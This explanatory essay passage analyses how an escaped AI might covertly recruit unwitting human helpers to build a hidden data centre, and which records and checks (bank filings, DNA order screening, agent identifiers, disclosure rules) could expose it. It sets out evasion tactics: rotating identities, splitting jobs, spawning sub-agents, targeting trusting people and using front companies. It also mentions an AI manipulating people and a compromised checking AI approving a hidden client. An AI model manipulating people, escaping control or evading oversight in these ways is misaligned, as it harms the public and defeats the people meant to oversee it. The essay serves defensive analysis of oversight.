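An AI can steer people without sophisticated tricks. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed decisions with AI agents. Agents with a hidden aim moved people's preferences towards harmful options, and they were no more effective when given a set of established manipulation techniques.

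A warning can change what people do even when it doesn't help them recognise manipulation. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, pushed particular brands or used other scripted tricks. They could flag anything that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the tricks. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards. A cartoon dog that spoke up when it detected a trick cut this to 53.7%, although it didn't lead people to flag more tricks. Explaining the tricks beforehand made no significant difference.

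That last result is discouraging for anyone who relies on general wariness, which is much like a briefing heard long ago. Distrusting AI seemed to help a little, since people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot (a correlation of 0.22). But differences in trust accounted for only about 5% of the variation in what people did.

### Refusing an AI and refusing a person

Many people refuse when a request is openly dishonest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* describes experiments in which people reported results on someone else's behalf and earned money for following that person's instructions. When told to cheat as much as possible, many reported honestly. About 25% to 40% complied fully, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*. At that rate of compliance, a client who needs one dishonest helper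 would usually find one by asking a handful of people.

Knowing that a request came from an AI may not make people more likely to refuse it. Leib and colleagues had 1,817 people roll a die in private and paid them more for reporting a higher number. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who received no advice reported 3.99 on average, so some were already lying. Those who read AI-written advice encouraging them to lie reported 4.60, roughly doubling the exaggeration. People who were told that an AI had written this advice reported almost the same number, 4.62. Human-written advice to lie had about the same effect, and advice to be honest had no effect, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

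In the study by Leib and colleagues, even people who were not told the source of the advice knew there was a 50% chance it came from an AI. The label therefore only removed doubt about the source, which may have weakened its effect.

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, found a different result. In four experiments with 1,701 people, participants were consistently less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, partly because they saw less of a mind in the AI. In one of the experiments, participants' own money was at stake.

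This may only reflect an AI's weak authority as a boss, rather than moral resistance to machines. *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) found that people also pay less attention to an AI supervisor's good advice, and worry less about what the AI would think of them. People followed the advice more when the AI seemed more human, so an AI could recover some of the lost obedience by adopting a name and a friendly manner.

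In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested obedience to a rule that raised no moral question. They showed each of 977 Americans 20 ten-cent coins, which disappeared one per second. Participants could press a button at any time to keep what was left, but the rule was to wait until a sign changed after 12 seconds. Waiting cost them $1.20 and benefited nobody, and there was no penalty for breaking the rule. When participants knew that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3% obeyed it, compared with 63.9% when another Prolific user had chosen it.

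These results are consistent if people discount an AI's instructions mainly when the alternative is a human boss whose good opinion they want. The advisers in Leib's experiment and the rule-setters in Suri's were strangers with no power over anyone. A courier's customer is also a stranger, and the courier is paid to do what customers ask, so his situation seems closer to these two experiments than to that of an employee with an AI supervisor. He also has no dishonest instruction to resist. Of the four experiments, the one with the coins is the most like his job, because its instruction looked harmless and had no obvious reason behind it. About two-thirds of people followed that instruction at their own expense.

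### Reporting

A person who refuses a job avoids taking part in the plan, but the AI can still ask somebody else. Reporting the request can protect other people too, though it takes effort.

Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*, studied whether people will pay to report wrongdoing. Participants told a human or an AI agent how far to put profit ahead of accuracy when reporting die rolls, and inflated reports could cost a charity money. Another 300 people saw these instructions and could give up some of their own money to flag them, which transferred the first participant's gain to the charity. They flagged worse instructions more often, whether the instructions were for a human or an AI agent. Participants had given the AI agents worse instructions, but the flags fully cancelled the extra harm.

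These observers could read the instruction, while the courier sees only a storage unit's address. People have little reason to pay to report a request if they cannot tell how bad it is.

Even people who know that a message is malicious often delete it without reporting it. In Francia's experiment, everyone knew that the emails were phishing, and one of the four possible answers was to report them. As the emails became more personal, people who did not intend to click chose to report them less often and delete them more often. Nobody seems to have measured how often gig workers report a strange job, or what happens when they do.

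### How many helpers before the first report?

A simple calculation shows how differently refusals and reports affect an AI's plan. Suppose an AI approaches people one at a time. Each person accepts with probability *a*, reports the approach effectively with probability *s*, and otherwise ignores it. "Effectively" means that the report stops the whole plan. The chance that the AI gets *m* acceptances before any such report is

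*P* = (*a* / (*a* + *s*))^*m*

If *a* is 5% and *s* is 1%, then of every 100 people approached, about five accept, one reports and 94 do neither. The 94 only take up the AI's time, so they don't affect the odds of getting an acceptance before a report. Of the six who accept or report, five accept, so those odds are 5 in 6, or 83%. To get ten helpers before anyone reports it, the AI needs this to happen ten times in a row, and the chance of that is 16%.

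The table keeps *a* at 5% and shows what happens if effective reports are rarer.

| Helpers needed | 1 in 100 people reports effectively | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 40% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 16% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 14% | 82% |

If nobody reports anything, refusals only make the AI ask more people. When 5% of people accept, it needs to approach about 200 to find ten helpers. If the public became more wary and only 0.5% accepted, it would need to approach about 2,000, which would cost $60 at three cents a message.

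Refusals do more good when some people report, because the AI then has to approach more people, any of whom might report it. Only the ratio of *a* to *s* matters in the formula, so halving the number of people who accept has the same effect as doubling the number who report. Either change would cut the AI's chance of getting ten helpers from 16% to about 3%. The ratio also gives the average number of helpers the AI has recruited when the first effective report arrives. If 5% accept and 1% report, the average is five, which is enough to fit out the warehouse if the AI is lucky.

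The same formula shows how hard it would be for an AI to recruit strangers openly. If it told people what it wanted, and one in 10,000 agreed to help and one in 10,000 reported it effectively, its chance of getting ten knowing helpers before anyone effectively reported it would be about 1 in 1,000. In reality, far more than one in 10,000 people would probably report it.

### Where the calculation can mislead

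The 1% chance of an effective report is only an assumption, and it is probably much too high for a well-split job. The electrician who upgraded the warehouse's power supply had almost no evidence that anything was wrong. Suppose half the tradespeople an AI contacts accept a job like his, and one in 10,000 reports it effectively. The AI could then hire 1,000 of them with an 82% chance of no effective report. Splitting the job makes people both more likely to accept and less likely to report.

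Someone also has to believe the report and act on it. A police officer would probably do little about a call from a courier who had been asked to leave a box at a storage unit. If one person in 100 reports an approach but the authorities act on only one report in ten, *s* is 0.1% and the chance of getting ten helpers rises from 16% to 82%.

Even if somebody acts on a report, the plan may continue. An AI could use a different name with each helper, so that it would lose only one account and one errand if a helper reported it. It could then try again, as Mythos 5 considered doing after somebody publicly challenged its code. It could also approach all the helpers at once. If ten couriers accepted at noon and finished by evening, a report that took a week to reach someone who could act on it would come too late to stop them.

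The formula also assumes that everyone is equally wary, so it underestimates the chances of an AI that can choose its targets. Suppose half the population is wary, with 1% accepting and 1.9% reporting effectively, while the other half is trusting, with 9% accepting and 0.1% reporting effectively. The averages are still 5% and 1%. An AI that approached people at random would still have a 16% chance of getting ten helpers, but one that could pick out the trusting half would have a 90% chance. This AI would never contact the courier, so his wariness would make no difference to it.

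An AI might find it hard to identify the trusting half, since age and knowledge of AI didn't reliably predict who would spot a machine in Jones and Bergen's games. But it could hire people for harmless errands first and keep using those who asked no questions. It would then need fewer recruits, because each could do many errands. Or it could tailor its requests, as phishing emails do. If personal details in the requests doubled the share of people who accepted and halved the share who reported effectively, the chance of getting ten helpers would rise from 16% to 61%.

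Some of the formula's other simplifications make the AI's task look easier than it is. The formula ignores anyone who accepts a task and reports it later, such as a freelancer who finds racks of servers in what the electrician calls a cold store. A public report can also put others on guard. The AI can't tell who will report it until it has asked, so even a small errand could expose its whole plan unless it has kept its errands well separated.

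### What more suspicion would cost

Even if reporting protects so well, people who reported more would often be wrong. In an earlier Turing test, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), people talked to one partner for five minutes and said whether it was human. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human only 67% of the time. At those rates, a worker who refused every client who seemed like a machine would turn away a third of the human clients and still work for about half of the machines.

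Wariness would also make people use honest AI systems less. Musaffar and colleagues point out that an assistant can abruptly lose people's trust after too many reckless mistakes, whether or not it means any harm. Someone who stops listening to a useful assistant to avoid its bad advice also loses its good advice.

Automated detectors face the same tradeoff between missing real threats and raising false alarms. *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested whether language models could identify malicious AI assistants from their conversations with simulated users. When the models answered yes or no, they almost never flagged a harmless assistant but missed 73% of the malicious ones. They missed only 20% when they scored each assistant from 0 to 10 and the researchers treated any score of 2 or higher as a warning. Using such a low threshold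 on millions of real conversations could flag many harmless assistants.

Too many reports would also make each one less effective. The electrician's odds of working on a harmful project were 1 to 10,000, so if every tradesperson reported jobs like his, the police would receive 10,000 false reports for each true one. One officer would need about five years to check them at an hour each, and would probably stop reading carefully long before finding the report about the warehouse.

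## What records and checks can reveal that a single helper cannot see

The police officer with 10,000 false reports could sort them much faster if he knew which ones concerned the same client. An electrician's report of a heavy power supply is almost useless by itself, but it would justify a visit if the lease, the cooling and the crates at the same warehouse were all traced to one company that nobody had heard of. A bank that handled all five payments could make that connection, although none of the five workers could.

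An institution can notice patterns that its workers miss without being more suspicious than they are. It needs a record of each job and a way to link the records, such as a name, an address or a payment card. Each company that sent a laptop to Christina Chapman, who hosted the machines for North Korean programmers, knew only that a new recruit lived in Arizona. A delivery firm that compared addresses might have noticed dozens of companies sending laptops to one home. The seven screening rules that Mehta and Deshkumar wrote for RentAHuman apply to one post at a time, so they would not detect a pattern like this.

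### What banks add up

Banks have done this kind of work for decades. They start by checking each new customer's identity, which stops some people from using false names. The check does little to stop a money mule, because she opens the account with her own passport.

Companies are harder to check because the person who signs the forms may not be the real owner. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, began collecting the names of companies' owners in early 2024. According to GAO (2026), Congress's auditor, a rule issued in March 2025 then exempted about 99% of the businesses that had been required to report. If an accountant registered an American company for a hidden AI today, FinCEN's database would probably contain nothing about who controlled the company.

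American banks report cash transactions of more than $10,000. According to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*, they add up each customer's cash transactions over a business day. A customer who deposits $4,000 in cash at each of three branches in one day will still trigger a report. Three mules who deposit $4,000 each probably won't, unless the bank realizes that they are working for the same person.

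When a pattern looks wrong, a bank sends FinCEN a suspicious activity report. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million of these, or about 13,000 a day, along with 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to share information with one another about possible money laundering or terrorism, but only about 65,000 of the suspicious activity reports (1.4%) mentioned such sharing. Most banks seem to report only what they see in their own accounts, but FinCEN can combine the reports.

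Combining reports from different institutions can reveal networks. GRC Report's *FinCEN Says Financial Institutions Flagged Nearly $5 Billion* describes an analysis of 67,540 reports connected with suspected human smuggling. Some kinds of institution flagged senders with no verifiable relationship to the people they were paying, while others flagged travel agencies that might have been moving migrants. Compliance Week's *FinCEN flags $9 billion in Iranian shadow-banking activity* describes how FinCEN used reports in the same way to identify about $9 billion that may have passed through hidden Iranian banking networks in 2024.

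However, few reports start an investigation. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the US tax authority, opened 11.7% of their cases in fiscal 2025 because of a filing to FinCEN. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) estimates that this was about 275 cases, but he leaves out those that began with other kinds of filing, such as cash reports. Including them, his estimate of 2,631 total investigations gives about 308, or one for every 93,000 filings. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some connection to the reports, but FinCEN doesn't say how many FBI cases began with one.

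The filings are much more useful once investigators already have a suspect. In 88.6% of the cases that the IRS investigators opened, somebody had already filed at least one report on the main subject. The filings are less useful for finding new suspects, which is discouraging for anyone hoping that banks would notice a hidden AI before people had another reason to look for one.

### Orders for DNA

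Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A technician who receives a tube of it can't tell what it is by looking, and a client could easily give her a harmless reason for the work. The supplier has the sequence, so it can compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms. It can also check whether the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the US think tank Institute for Progress, argues that this makes DNA orders more useful to check than orders for most laboratory supplies, since an order for pipettes gives almost no clue to its purpose.

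Splitting an order among several suppliers weakens this check, just as splitting a task weakens a worker's suspicion, because each supplier sees only a part, which may look harmless. A 2024 US framework, available online from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told suppliers to look for dangerous combinations in one customer's orders over time, but each supplier can check only the orders it receives. IFP calls detecting split orders as much a coordination problem as a technical one.

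Several proposals would let suppliers combine what they know. *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis* recommends a shared database of orders. IFP reports early work on an industry clearinghouse and suggests a credential that a researcher would obtain once and show to every supplier. The credential would save her from repeating the same checks and link her orders across suppliers. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reprints an open letter in which scientists, technologists and former White House officials ask Congress to require suppliers to keep records as well as screen orders. Investigators could then trace a threat even if no single order had looked worrying.

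A White House policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires anyone with federal funding for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that a federal standards agency has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories. NTI wants Congress to close this gap by combining two bills, neither of which has passed yet.

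Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomes the new US policy on synthetic DNA but warns that someone could still split an order among several suppliers (王方, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, China Science Daily). The FBI and other authorities will receive flagged orders and could compare those from different suppliers, but they would not receive the parts that looked harmless.

### Identifying AI agents

Someone who receives messages from AI agents may have no way to tell whether two of them came from the same agent. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, proposed that companies running agents attach an identifier to what each agent sends out, monitor its actions as they happen, and keep logs of them. The identifier could lead to a file, which they call an agent card, with details such as the agent's user, its developer and the tools it can use. In one hypothetical example,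 a regulator who hears that an agent is running financial scams takes the identifier from the transactions, finds the card, and asks the company running the agent to investigate or shut it down.

With identifiers like these, an agent that wrote to all five warehouse workers would have left the same identifier with each of them. It could have avoided this by creating five sub-agents and having each write to one worker. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a follow-up by Chan and others, therefore suggests identifiers that link sub-agents to the agent that started them. It also warns that someone could steal an identifier.

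Without a common identifier, even companies with good security may each hold only part of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives a recent example. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, stopped an autonomous attack on its systems and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in a test it was running, and the attack had come from that test. The paper proposes that in such cases the victim send details of the encounter to the AI company responsible, which would find the session and the account behind it. Agents would not otherwise have to reveal their owners.

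An AI that had escaped its developer would not use an honest identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services could turn away agents without one, but concede that an agent could avoid this by using a website as a person would.

An escaped AI would also need somewhere to run. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could look for very large deployments of agents and ask the customers running them to prove they have safeguards. They cite a 2023 proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for these companies to check their customers' identities, as banks do. Such a check would stop an AI that had no identity to present, but not one that rented through a real company with a real director. An AI running on a few servers in its own warehouse would not face the check.

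### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. It requires anyone who provides an AI system that interacts directly with people to make sure those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists AI agents among the systems covered. Companies must also mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video so that software can detect it, and older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

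The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for many high-risk systems, including those used in employment, until December 2027. Article 50 is also narrower than what Chan and colleagues proposed. It requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI, but not which one, so the disclosure would not show two workers that they had the same client.

Disclosure would help the army officer more than the courier, who would still not know what the parcel was for. People in the experiments with dice and coins were also about as ready to follow an AI as they were to follow a person. A legal duty on developers does not help with an AI that its developer no longer controls.

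The law could still help indirectly. RentAHuman's labels for clients did not help workers who wanted to avoid AI. If most AI systems marked their text, a marketplace could detect the marks and correct such labels automatically. Chan and colleagues caution that users may find the marks easy to remove.

### What the checks would find at the warehouse

Suppose all of these measures were in force where the AI wants its hidden data centre.

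| Measure | What it could reveal | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank records | One new company is paying for the lease, power, cooling, haulage and racks. | Payments from several companies at different banks |
| Agent identifiers and logs | The same agent wrote to all five workers. | An AI on its own servers that passes for a person |
| Disclosure | The client is an AI. | An ordinary reason for the job |
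| Identity checks by computing companies | A particular company is renting a large amount of computing power. | Servers that the company owns |

Only the linked records in the first two rows reveal much about purpose. Even they would show a data centre but not what it was for, so somebody would have to ask. The bank could ask to meet the company's owner, which an honest business should be able to arrange within days. An unwitting director would have to admit that she had never met the owner. To get through the meeting, the AI would need someone who knew the truth and was willing to lie. Checks like these might therefore help mainly by forcing an AI to rely on knowing helpers, who are harder to find and can expose the plan.

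These checks wouldn't deter a committed knowing helper, who can show her own passport and lie about the rest. But they could still expose her, because her name would be on the lease, the bank account and the delivery receipts, and investigators who became suspicious of one could trace it to the others. Analysts linked three Russian saboteurs this way, through the account that paid them.

### Turning a helper into a witness

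Linked records also make a weak report from a helper more valuable. A courier who tells the police about a storage unit gives them an address but no evidence of a crime. If the police can find out who rents the unit and what else that person has paid for, they may be able to work out what is going on even if the courier understood none of it.

American investigators can already use FinCEN to ask thousands of banks and other institutions whether a suspect has accounts or transactions with them. In fiscal 2025 they sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations and received 64,259 positive replies, an average of about nine per person or organisation. But the law allows such a request only when there is credible evidence of terrorism or money laundering, so an odd delivery would not be enough to justify one.

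Helpers also need a reason to come forward. The FBI warns that even unwitting money mules may face punishment, which gives a worried mule a good reason to say nothing. A channel that protected people who reported early would probably encourage more helpers to come forward. Since 2021, FinCEN has run a whistleblower programme that offers protection and money for information about violations of the banking rules. It evaluated 198 new tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025, compared with 4.8 million reports from institutions. It had not yet finished the rule that will let whistleblowers apply for awards.

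*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which draws on the views of 23 experts, finds that there is no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. Two companies that encountered the same agent might therefore describe it so differently that nobody would connect their reports.

An anonymous reporting channel would suit a frightened helper but make her account harder to check. The AI could also use it to send in thousands of false reports about honest businesses.

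### Privacy, cost and who does the checking

Linking records means watching many people who have done nothing wrong. Anthony objects that American officials and their partner agencies searched the filings 63.9 million times in a year without warrants. He argues that most filings help only after investigators have a suspect, so investigators should go to a judge first and then to the bank. The IRS (2026) takes the opposite view. Its criminal investigators search the filings in 94% of their cases, and their head says the filings are "often the first signal that something isn't right".

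Anthony's argument is reasonable for ordinary crime, because a victim or a witness usually gives the police somewhere to start. A job that has been split well among helpers may have neither. Nobody can ask for a warrant to investigate a client that nobody suspects, so somebody would have to compare records beforehand to find one. A clearinghouse could do this without reading every record, by looking only for orders that fit together and uncovering the names behind them when it found a match.

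AI agents make the privacy problem worse. Chan and colleagues point out that if people use agents for most of their affairs, logs of the agents' activity would record most of what those people do, and a few companies would hold the logs. They suggest collecting more detail only where the risk is higher, and giving most officials totals instead of individual records. They also call for more research before anyone puts their proposals into practice.

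The cost to honest businesses can be very large. Anthony cites an estimate that financial institutions spend $59 billion a year complying with the banking rules. Some of that effort seems wasted. In another report, GAO concludes that FinCEN could reduce the number of cash reports that nobody uses without making the rest less useful to investigators.

False alarms would also remain. If the clues at the warehouse overlap, inspectors who waited until they had seen all five would still visit 625 honest sites for each hidden one. That rate is far too high for police raids but perhaps acceptable for phone calls asking to speak to the owner.

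Jobs in several countries are harder to link. IFP counts about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA worldwide, with 25% in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the EU, so no single government can see most of the orders. A country's rules can affect suppliers abroad when customers want access to its large market. IFP mentions a German supplier that adopted better screening because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Financial investigators have gone further by exchanging information across borders. FinCEN and its counterparts abroad belong to a network with 182 members. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN answered 1,115 of the 1,131 requests it received from them, but the people making those requests already knew what to ask about.

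IFP also argues that screening is still useful when one supplier is careless. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which. According to IFP's model, screening achieves almost nothing when few suppliers do it, but improves quickly once more than 50% or 60% of them do. But unlike a car thief who fears arrest, a customer who is an unwitting helper doesn't know there is anything to fear, so screening can only deter whoever is using her.

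AI could make checking much cheaper. IFP cites a study in which checking a DNA customer cost $14.04 when a person did it and $1.18 when an AI gathered the information and a person reviewed it. The AI's part cost about 20 cents, so at the study's wage of $54 an hour, the remaining dollar pays for roughly one minute of the reviewer's time. In one minute, a reviewer can do little except trust the AI's summary. If the AI doing the checking were itself misaligned, or if another AI had hacked it, it could approve the hidden client, and the reviewer who signed off would become an unwitting helper. A supplier could guard against this by having people recheck a random sample of customers from scratch, at about $14 each.
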